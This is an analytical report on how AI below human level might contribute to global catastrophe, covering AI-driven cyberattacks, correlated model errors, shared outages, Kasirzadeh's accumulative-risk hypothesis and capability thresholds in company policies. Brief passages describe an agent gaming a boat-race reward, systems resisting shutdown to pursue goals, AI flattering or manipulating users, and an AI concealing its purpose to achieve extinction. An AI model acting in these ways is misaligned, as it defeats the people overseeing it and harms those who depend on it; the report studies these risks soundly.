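An attacker needs only one way into a network, while its owner has to protect all of them. An attacker can also use an unreliable AI agent, because one success in 100 attempts is enough, whereas a hospital can't accept a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down its systems even once a week. David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

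Defenders also have advantages. They can search their code for flaws before anyone else sees it, and one correction can protect everyone who installs it. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed over a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. AI agents are also easier to detect because they try everything in quick succession, though the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

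Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until people install the correction, or patch. Publishing a patch also tells attackers that the flaw exists. The dangerous period is roughly:

*days exposed = days until the owner installs the patch − days until attackers can exploit the flaw*

In an invented example, attackers used to need 30 days to exploit a software flaw and owners took 40 days to patch it, which left systems exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts these times to 1 day and 20 days, the exposure grows to 19 days, even though owners patch twice as fast. To keep it at 10 days, they would have to patch within 11 days.

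That is difficult for a hospital or power company, which may need to test each patch and schedule a restart of its equipment. Hurried patches can also cause outages. The NCSC's technology chief has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers old flaws, according to The Record. By December, the agency was advising them to patch within hours and to connect fewer systems to the internet.

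Former US official Rob Joyce compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does great damage but also clears away dry brush. Old flaws would disappear as people found them, and the remaining systems would be safer. This could well happen, but programmers keep introducing new flaws as they write new software. The NCSC also hopes that AI agents will eventually defend networks. According to Futurescot, the agency plans "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain break-ins as they happen.

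The NCSC found that attackers had so far exploited only familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This may change. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency reported on 1 December that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, even though the testers had not planted a flaw for them to find. If attackers get models that can find unknown flaws in real systems, installing every available patch will no longer be enough. For the next few years, AI will probably favour attackers against any organisation that patches slowly, but it's much less clear who will benefit in the long run.

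### What an attack would need to become a global catastrophe

Most attacks, even successful ones, would fall far short of 10 million deaths. To get there, several other things would have to go wrong as well:

| | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | A laboratory, supplies and biological material | Computers and access to a suitable model |
| Skill | Reliable laboratory work over a long project | Knowledge of the systems that keep people alive |
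| Intent | A willingness to kill people indiscriminately | A wish for lasting destruction rather than money or secrets |
| Spread | A disease that passes easily between people | The same weakness in many essential systems |
| Failed response | Late detection, or too few vaccines and treatments | Essential services that stay down for weeks |

AI helps attackers most directly by supplying skills they lack. Biological attackers must still obtain materials, and even those with money and education can fail. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks caused no known deaths. AI advice might have corrected some of the cult's mistakes, though it would not have removed every practical difficulty. This is a good reason to worry about AI helping people who already have some training.

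Most potential attackers do not want to cause a global catastrophe. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, though it will probably make them faster and more efficient. A criminal who demands a ransom wants the victim to survive and pay. A state may want to damage an enemy, but a contagious disease could easily spread back to its own population. Few people are therefore willing to cause a pandemic, though a successful attack would not require many people.

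Biological attacks and cyberattacks differ most in how they spread. A contagious disease can reach millions of people without any further effort by the attacker. Malicious software can also copy itself from computer to computer, but it kills people only if it stops something they depend on. In 2017, NotPetya, a program that the United States and Britain attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage. Many of its victims had not installed a patch that Microsoft had released three months earlier. NotPetya, which did not use AI, was one of the most destructive cyberattacks ever. Yet it would take a thousand attacks of that size to cause $10 trillion of damage, which is clearly a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition.

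A cyberattack could more plausibly contribute to a catastrophe with another main cause than cause one by itself. An attack on hospitals during a pandemic would weaken the response, and hacking a military command centre could make a nuclear crisis worse. In its announcement *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC says it expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. But engineers can usually restore a damaged computer system from a backup, while a new virus may keep spreading between people for years. Biological attacks therefore seem more likely than cyberattacks to cause a global catastrophe directly, even though AI has so far visibly increased only cyberattacks.

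### How ability and use combine

Deployment-driven accounts and capability-threshold models each fit these dangers only partly. A model can help an attacker without matching humans at everything, but it needs a specific ability. A chatbot that knew no biology would not help anyone make a virus, however many people used it. AI companies therefore set thresholds for biological and cyber abilities in particular.

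The ability alone does not determine the risk either. As an illustration, imagine that 100 groups try to cause a pandemic over ten years and that each has a one-in-10,000 chance of success:

*100 × 1/10,000 = 1%*

If AI doubled each group's chance of success, the total risk would rise to about 2%. If easier access to AI also persuaded three times as many groups to try, the risk would rise to about 6%. The first increase depends on what the model can do, and the second on who can get it and how much they expect it to help. People might make more attempts even if they greatly overestimated that help.

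The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 show how much harm can come from wider use of existing capabilities. New tools made older models effective and cheap to run, so attackers did not need the newest ones. The NCSC says these tools gave attackers nothing a typical hacker could not already get, yet attacks rose sharply. A test that only measured whether a model could invent a new kind of attack would have missed this danger.

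In biology, the risk may depend more on whether AI help passes a threshold, because help with half the steps is of little use to someone who can't complete the rest. But nobody knows where that threshold lies, and it would be lower for a trained biologist than for the students in the 2025 trial. Some defences don't depend on knowing the threshold. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse a suspicious request, and a hospital can install a patch, without knowing which AI model the attacker used.

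## Whether shared failures and smaller harms could add up to a global catastrophe

A hospital can lose its computers when software it relies on stops working, even if nobody attacked it. A nearby hospital that uses different software can take the patients, but if both rely on the same AI model, they may fail on the same day.

Most of AI's effects on climate, war, disease and public opinion look modest or uncertain individually. Together, they could do much more harm if many institutions depend on the same few AI systems and fail at the same time, or if small harms weaken a society until it can't survive a crisis it would once have managed.

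### Ten power companies and one model

Imagine ten neighbouring power companies that use AI to forecast how much electricity their customers will need the next day. Each company's forecast is badly wrong on 5% of days, which leaves that company short of power. It can then buy from its neighbours, as long as no more than two of the ten are short at once.

The companies might use ten unrelated models, or they might all use the same one. They might also use models from ten developers that have a flaw in common. In that case, assume that unusual weather fools every model on 1% of days and that the remaining errors are unrelated. With these invented numbers, the chances on a given day are:

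| | Ten unrelated models | One shared model | Ten models with a common flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company is short | 60% | 95% | 66% |
| One or two are short | 39% | 0% | 33% |
| Three or more are short | 1.2% | 5% | 1.6% |
| All ten are short | 1 in 10 trillion | 5% | 1% |

Each company gets a bad forecast equally often in all three cases, and sharing one model makes trouble-free days more common. But the shared model fails on one day in twenty, and then no company has power to sell. With unrelated models, this would practically never happen, because the chance of all ten failing on the same day is 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

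Buying from different developers helps less when their systems share a flaw. The shared flaw causes only a fifth of each company's errors, but it raises the chance that all the companies fail together from one in ten trillion to one in a hundred. A company couldn't discover this by testing only its own forecasts, because its error rate is 5% whether or not other companies share its errors.

### How often different models make the same mistake

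Different language models make some of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71, to measure how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if errors were random. On the smaller one, where questions have four options, they did so 60% of the time, compared with a third if errors were random.

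Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate, Kim and colleagues' fitted statistical model gives about 74%. The mistakes of more accurate models are therefore more likely to be the same ones, but these models make fewer mistakes, so they don't necessarily fail together more often.

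Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer who bought one to check the other would have had almost no protection when both were wrong, and no way of knowing about this gap.

The comparison with random errors makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Exam writers include wrong answers that look right, so two people misled by the same one would also agree. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and answering exam questions is very different from running a power grid.

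Still, the results weaken the case for a common safety measure, having a second model check the first. When Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers, the markers gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview (0.75^20). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Presumably some of these people were unsuitable, and good human recruiters would also have agreed to reject many of them, so errors don't explain the whole difference. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects can't count on getting an interview from an employer that uses a different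 model.

### When everyone sells at once

In a financial market, shared reactions can do more damage because they change prices. If many investment funds use similar models and sell the same shares, the price drops, and the lower price leads the models to sell more. The eventual fall is:

*total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − fraction passed on)*

If each 1% fall in price causes enough selling to lower the price by another 0.5%, an initial fall of 1% grows to 2% in total. If each 1% fall instead causes a further 0.8% fall, the total is 5%, and at 0.9% it is 10%. At 1%, the price keeps falling until something else stops it. AI could increase the further fall by making funds react more alike, and a small increase adds much more to the total when the further fall is already large.

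Regulators have taken this possibility seriously. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, warned in 2024 that AI could make markets move together more and leave financial companies dependent on a few suppliers. The Bank of England warned in 2025 that firms with similar AI models might take similar positions and then make a crisis worse by acting alike. Both warnings were mainly about what could happen as AI use grew.

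Much simpler trading software has already contributed to sudden crashes. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly. Exchanges have since tightened the rules that pause trading when prices move too fast, which gives people time to check whether anything is wrong.

A long financial crisis is more dangerous than a crash that lasts minutes. Some estimates of the output that the United States alone lost after the 2008 crisis exceed the $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe. That crisis grew out of years of bad lending, which falling house prices exposed. AI might therefore do more harm in lending than in trading. If many banks used models that underestimated the same risk, bad loans could build up for years before anyone noticed, and pausing the stock market would not help borrowers repay them.

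### Seven outages in seven days

In November 2026, a series of outages made many people suspect that something was badly wrong with the world's computer systems. The Associated Press covered them in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). On 11 November, a Microsoft failure disrupted email and office software worldwide. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded planes across the United States for over four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. On 16 November, a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and United Airlines had a separate outage. Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had problems the next day.

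The US government said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. The companies likewise said there was no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. (Someone did hack an unclassified CIA system, but that was a separate incident.)

Seven outages in seven days may well be a coincidence. If outages of this size happened at random, at an assumed average of two a week, a week with seven or more would come about once every four years, and people would remember it better than the quiet weeks.

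Microsoft said that neither AI nor agents caused its outage. It partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. The NSA outage has a more plausible connection to AI. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and an alert in October led organisations to install patches urgently. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart afterwards, including the NSA's. The agency said only that the network went down during routine maintenance.

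If Clayton is right, AI contributed to the outage by helping to find real flaws faster than engineers could safely fix them. This will probably happen again. On the day of the NSA outage, the US authorities urged organisations to install another fix, for a flaw in the programming language Java that a security company said it had found with AI's help.

A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 is a much clearer example of a shared failure. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and other organisations within hours. No AI model caused it, but an AI service with as many customers could fail just as widely after a bad update. The failure might also be harder to notice, because a model that has begun to give slightly worse medical advice still looks as if it is working, unlike a computer that won't start.

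Most organisations recovered from the CrowdStrike failure within days. The grounding of planes in November was also a fairly safe failure, because passengers lost time and money but did not fly without reliable communications. To cause a global catastrophe, a shared failure would have to last much longer or happen when people were already struggling with something else.

### Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses

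The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks that repeated damage could itself bring about such a moment. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could destroy humanity or permanently cripple it. On the "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent AI does so in a sudden, large-scale event. The usual illustration is Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that takes over the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible, killing everyone in the process. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it never recovers.

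| | Decisive hypothesis | Accumulative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the disturbance | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each with local effects |
| Path of spread | Quickly, through infrastructure that is almost all connected to the system | Slowly, from one part of society to another |
| Feedback | The AI keeps strengthening its own position | Political, economic and social problems make one another worse |
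| How it ends | The AI overwhelms human control | Society has become too weak to survive a shock |

Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative hypothesis to climate change, in which each emission is minor but the total is dangerous. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so emissions add up, and scientists can estimate how much warming a given amount causes. But nobody knows how long the damage from a false story or a blackout lasts, or what unit to use to add the two together.

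The hypothesis is still useful because it connects harms that researchers usually study separately. Researchers who study privacy, bias or misinformation rarely ask whether these problems could make a catastrophe more likely, and those who study extinction often ignore them. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh draws on Kasirzadeh to criticise a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne of how humanity might survive AI. Vredenburgh argues that they would have to complicate their model to include other ways an existential threat could develop.

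### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with the "perfect storm MISTER", a thought experiment set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilisation and rights infringement.

In this world, fake videos are almost impossible to tell from real ones. Criminals use AI to break into household devices and link them into networks that can attack power grids. Governments of all kinds watch their citizens, who begin to censor themselves and stop trusting institutions. AI also helps create complicated financial products that look safer than they are.

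Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts cause markets to crash, and riots follow. People have seen so much propaganda that they don't believe official instructions. AI errors that were minor in normal times now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

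Kasirzadeh does not present this scenario as a forecast and gives no probabilities. AI-assisted cyberattacks rose sharply in autumn 2026 and many governments use AI for surveillance, so parts of the scenario already exist. Other parts go far beyond the evidence. The scenario requires propaganda powerful enough to stop countries from cooperating, but Stray and colleagues found that changing people's social media feeds had only a small effect on hostility between parties. It also includes a blackout on three continents, which would require attackers to get into many separate grids with different owners and equipment.

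The chance of several disasters happening together can be much higher than the product of their separate probabilities, because one disaster can cause the others. Suppose that a continent-wide blackout, a market crash and serious riots each have a 1% chance of happening in a given year. If they were unrelated, the chance of all three in the same year would be one in a million. But a blackout that lasted weeks would almost certainly crash the markets and could easily start riots. If it did both half the time, the chance of all three would be at least one in 200. The chance of a combined disaster therefore depends mainly on how likely the first disaster is and how likely it is to cause the others.

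Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which harms accumulate into a global catastrophe that need not be existential. This version is much easier to defend because the collapse would not have to be permanent. A blackout that cut off food, water and medicine across a continent for months could kill millions of people even if the survivors eventually restored power.

### Whether the collapse would be permanent

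The modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, which is Kasirzadeh's answer to the objection that humanity has survived every past collapse. Covid-19 began in one region and soon disrupted trade and daily life almost everywhere.

A collapse could now spread around the world. When the western Roman Empire fell, people in Persia and China hardly depended on it. Today, a long failure in a few countries that produce medicines, chips or fertiliser would harm people almost everywhere, and if every country were in trouble at once, none could give the others much help.

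Covid-19 is an awkward example for Kasirzadeh because it does not show that the world couldn't recover, and connections between countries also helped to end the emergency. Scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence within weeks of the first reported cases, and companies in several countries had vaccines in use within a year. The world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020 and more than made up the loss in 2021. A much worse shock might destroy those connections, but that needs a separate argument.

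### Whether anyone could predict it

Critics may also find the accumulative hypothesis too complex to be useful, since nobody can track how thousands of small disruptions affect one another. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects how the world works, and recommends using computer simulations to study how the risks interact.

This is a good reason to study the interactions. A danger can be real even if nobody can predict it, as with earthquakes. But the reply doesn't answer the practical part of the objection. A government that wants to act needs some idea of how close its society is to collapse, and Kasirzadeh says in a note that evaluating the critical thresholds is beyond the paper's scope.

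A very simple model shows how much depends on the missing measurements. Give a society a resilience of 100 points, and assume that a severe crisis will destroy it if its resilience has fallen to 60 or below. Each year:

*change in resilience = repairs − damage*

If AI-related disruptions remove 10 points a year and repairs restore 8, the society loses 2 points a year and is in danger after 20 years, but if repairs restore all 10, it is never in danger. A more elaborate simulation would have the same problem, because its result would also depend on rates of damage and repair that nobody has measured.

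Researchers might still be able to look for warning signs. Some ecosystems take longer to recover from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. If AI is gradually weakening societies in a similar way, banks, hospitals and power grids might also take longer to recover from failures of a given size. Researchers could check this against records of past outages, though they would have to allow for other causes, such as ageing equipment. Kasirzadeh lists the search for early warning signals as an open question.

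### Whether societies adapt between shocks

People also learn from disasters, and this may be the best objection to the accumulative hypothesis. Exchanges changed their rules after the crash of 2010, and the CrowdStrike failure gave companies a reason to install updates on a few computers first. If each shock leads to repairs like these, small harms could leave a society stronger. Kasirzadeh accepts that some places might recover but does not answer this objection.

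The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups resilience measures by whether they help to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt to the next one. The ten power companies could resist shared errors by using a non-AI forecasting method alongside the models. They could keep spare power plants ready to absorb the remaining errors, and practise restarting the grid to recover sooner. After a bad day, they might adapt by changing how much power they agree to hold in reserve. Most of these measures would help whatever caused the shortage, so the companies would not need to know how likely an AI failure was.

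Adaptation works best when people can see what went wrong. A blackout is obvious, and engineers can usually find its cause. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harms from everyday AI use are harder to notice because they build up through repeated conversations. Its examples are AI systems that flatter their users, manipulate them or gradually learn too much about them. The evidence here is thinner, since this is a position paper that argues partly from experience with social media, whose links with well-being vary widely from person to person. But if such harms are real, people may not repair them until they are large. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) raises a similar worry, that people could lose their agency without any clear moment when it happens.

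Adapting to one danger can also create another. Organisations hurried to install fixes for PHP to be safer, and according to Clayton, this took down a classified network at the NSA. A quick recovery may prevent useful changes. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring how well societies could withstand shocks from advanced AI, describes a tension between coping, which preserves an existing system, and adapting, which may require a different one. A hospital that restores its AI service within an hour has coped well, but it still depends on that service and may see no reason to train its staff to work without it.

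The accumulative hypothesis is therefore most plausible for harms that people are slow to notice or find hard to repair, and least plausible for visible failures with a clear cause. AI's record so far doesn't show that damage is outpacing repair, but it would be hard to rule this out because large companies and governments have relied heavily on these models for only a few years.

Kasirzadeh proposes different oversight for each hypothesis. Superintelligent AI would need central control, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. Accumulating harms would need many separate bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks that no single bank can see. At the least, these bodies could find out which hospitals, banks and power companies depend on the same AI models, which would be useful even if the hypothesis about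 accumulating harms turned out to be wrong.

### Catastrophe without extinction

Even a worldwide collapse would probably leave survivors. In 2025, a RAND team led by Michael Vermeer studied whether AI could kill every human being using nuclear war, diseases or changes to the climate, as he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove this. It assumed that an AI wanted to kill everyone and asked only whether the AI could succeed.

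Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions wouldn't reach everyone, because people are too numerous and spread out. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team concluded that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but that an AI would still have to find and kill the communities that isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers could neither determine whether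 extinction from pathogens was likely nor rule it out.

Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. An AI could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable with industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, but it would have to get hundreds of millions of tonnes produced without anyone stopping it.

Vermeer's team found that none of these scenarios could happen by accident, and that an AI would have to do four things to succeed in any of them: aim at extinction, control the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after the people who maintained it had died.

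*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, disagrees. A commenter defending it in the discussion below argues that an AI that had already taken control of humanity could easily kill everyone, because it could order some people to kill others and would have no reason to hurry. This is a fair criticism of how hard the RAND team makes extinction look, but it assumes an AI able to take control of humanity, so it has little bearing on AI below human level. Today's systems could not meet the last of the four requirements, which is to keep power stations and chip factories running without people.

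The RAND study is therefore good evidence that today's AI could not cause extinction by itself, but it is no evidence that AI won't contribute to a global catastrophe, because the team deliberately set aside "a simple global catastrophe or societal collapse" and looked only at the death of every human. Vermeer calls a nuclear war started by AI "cataclysmic", and such a war could kill hundreds of times as many people as the threshold for a global catastrophe. The study also doesn't refute Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, which would be correct if civilisation collapsed permanently but a billion people survived.

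RAND had already considered the broader category of catastrophe in its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which Congress required under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The law assigned the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate the assessment (Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). The report covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes, and estimates the likelihood and consequences of each where feasible. RAND found that the overall risk had increased in recent years and would probably keep increasing over the next decade, although the risk from supervolcanoes and from asteroids and comets should stay the same.

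That finding fits the idea that human activity is making the world more dangerous, but it can't show how much of the increase is due to AI. Sorting risks into six hazards also makes AI's contribution hard to classify. If a faulty AI summary helped to start a nuclear war, the deaths would fall under both AI and nuclear war.

The evidence is strongest for the early steps towards a catastrophe. Different AI models make the same mistakes, a single faulty update has disabled millions of computers, and a financial crisis that didn't involve AI has probably cost more than $10 trillion. The evidence is weaker that AI failures could kill 10 million people, which would probably require either a long loss of essential services or a simultaneous war or pandemic. There is little evidence for a permanent collapse besides thought experiments. Vermeer's few thousand survivors might be enough to save the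 species, but nobody knows how many people it would take to rebuild a civilisation, or how much of their knowledge would be on computers that no longer worked.

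## How these accounts differ from models based on a capability threshold

A faulty target list or a bad software patch can do harm even if the AI involved has no remarkable abilities. Much of the debate about AI, like the safety policies of the largest AI companies, is instead based on the idea that serious danger begins once an AI system gains a specified capability.

### The argument about superintelligence

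The best-known threshold is the point at which AI can improve itself. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". In the modern version, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) explains it, developers build a system that does AI research as well as they do and tell it to improve itself. The improved system does the research faster, and after enough rounds it becomes superintelligent.

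That would be a disaster only if the system's goals differed from people's, and Kasirzadeh describes two claims that explain why they might. Under the orthogonality thesis, a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, so even a very intelligent one might not be kind. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different goals would have the same reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. A superintelligent system could therefore take what people need to live, even if it bore them no malice.

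An old example, attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, is a machine that turns the Earth's resources into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI systems helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026 without doing this. That doesn't refute the argument, because those systems were not superintelligent and people directed the work.

Some weak AI systems already pursue the wrong goals. Brookings describes an AI that researchers trained to score points in a boat-racing game. It learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The mistake was harmless because the system could only steer a simulated boat. On this view, a capability threshold matters because the same kind of mistake becomes deadly in a much more capable system.

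Critics have most doubted the first step. In July 2025, Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That judgement is out of date. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic adds that AI cannot yet build its own successor unaided and that it will not inevitably do so.

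### The thresholds in company policies

AI companies have added several nearer thresholds to this distant one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. One covers models that significantly help people who have basic technical training, and the other covers models that could replace the few experts able to develop new weapons. The remaining two thresholds concern sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and AI that dramatically speeds up research.

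OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, and harmful manipulation.

An AI system could cross most of these thresholds without matching people across the full range of cognitive tasks, so someone who accepts a threshold model can also believe that AI below human level is dangerous. Threshold models differ from deployment-driven accounts on what makes the risk grow.

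OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concludes that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that level. Crossing the threshold led to stronger protections but did not keep Astra off the market. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes its wide release two days later. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing needs and that OpenAI is rewriting the framework itself.

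Anthropic's earlier policy specified the safeguards a model needed at each level of ability and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic describes the same race between teams as the earlier model when it argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay only in certain situations. For example, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The argument for this change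 is reasonable, but it means that a threshold in one company's policy does little to limit the total risk unless its competitors have similar ones.

### Anthropic crosses its own line

Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the announcement in an amended version of the company's prospectus.

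The threshold has two routes. The company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. "Twice as fast" means achieving two years of normal progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year:

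*normal progress in one year = 3 × 3 = 9 times*

*progress at double the rate = 9 × 9 = 81 times*

Doubling the productivity of researchers would not necessarily achieve this, since progress also depends on other things, such as the number of chips.

Anthropic relied on the second route and on a forecast. The policy applies should the company "observe or expect" the doubling, and Anthropic said it based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had seen in current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model did not seem to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the research.

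Outsiders had already come close to the same conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from figures in the private version of that risk report. AP (2026), summarising METR's broader assessment, said that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before.

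Outsiders cannot fully check these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. It adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The case only partly fits the threshold model. A threshold can be a useful early warning, and METR's finding of low risk shows that crossing one does not mean disaster is near. But this threshold, the industry's most prominent capability threshold, is partly a measure of deployment. It measures how fast a whole company works, which depends on how much its staff use AI as well as on what the AI can do. If Anthropic stopped using its models for research, the acceleration would shrink even though the models would be just as capable.

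### Legal lines drawn by computing power

Lawmakers often rely on a simpler measure, the number of computing operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue over $500 million.

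Computing power is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas it can only discover the model's abilities afterwards. The link between the two weakens over time, however. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as the research cited by the IEA suggests, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

*8 months × log₂(10) = about 27 months*

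By April 2028, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could match one that required 10²⁶ in January 2026. California's law would cover the older model but not the newer one unless lawmakers kept lowering the threshold, which would bring in more and more small developers.

A threshold based on training compute also misses systems that are dangerous because of where they are used. A feed-ranking model or a program that matches satellite images to target lists may take far less compute to train than a chatbot. The EU AI Act partly accounts for this by letting the European Commission also consider how many people use a model when deciding whether it poses systemic risk. Under the Act, 10,000 registered business users in the EU count as a sign of high impact.

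SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than 10 million deaths, but the definition leaves out harms that build up across thousands of incidents.

### Two formulas

In its simplest form, the threshold model is:

*risk = chance of crossing the line × chance of disaster after crossing it*

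If there is a 30% chance that someone builds a dangerously capable system within ten years, and a 10% chance that disaster follows, the risk is 3%. (All the numbers here are invented.)

Deployment-driven accounts multiply different things:

*yearly risk = uses × chance of a dangerous error × chance that nobody catches it × chance that it leads to catastrophe*

Suppose armies make 10,000 AI-assisted assessments a year during tense moments, and one in 100 contains a dangerous error. Suppose also that staff miss one error in ten, and one missed error in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe. Staff would then miss ten of the 100 errors each year, so the yearly risk of catastrophe would be 0.1%.

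If a better model makes half as many errors, but staff trust it more and miss three in ten, they miss 15 of the 50 errors and the risk rises to 0.15%. If armies also use AI twice as often because the model is better, the risk reaches 0.3%. If staff were as careful as before and use did not increase, the better model would cut the risk to 0.05%. Greater ability can therefore raise or lower the risk, which the threshold formula cannot represent.

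The formulas lead to different expectations:

| | Threshold model | Deployment-driven account |
|---|---|---|
| Companies stop improving AI today | The risk stays low if no model has crossed the line | The risk can keep growing as more people use AI |
| A far better model stays inside one company | The risk may jump | The risk changes little until people rely on the model |
| Evidence against it | Serious disasters from systems well below the line, or years of unprotected use above it without serious harm | Years of heavy use without more serious errors or near misses than in similar places without AI |
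| Who can reduce the risk | A few AI developers, their chip suppliers and the governments that regulate them | Armies, hospitals, social media companies and their regulators |

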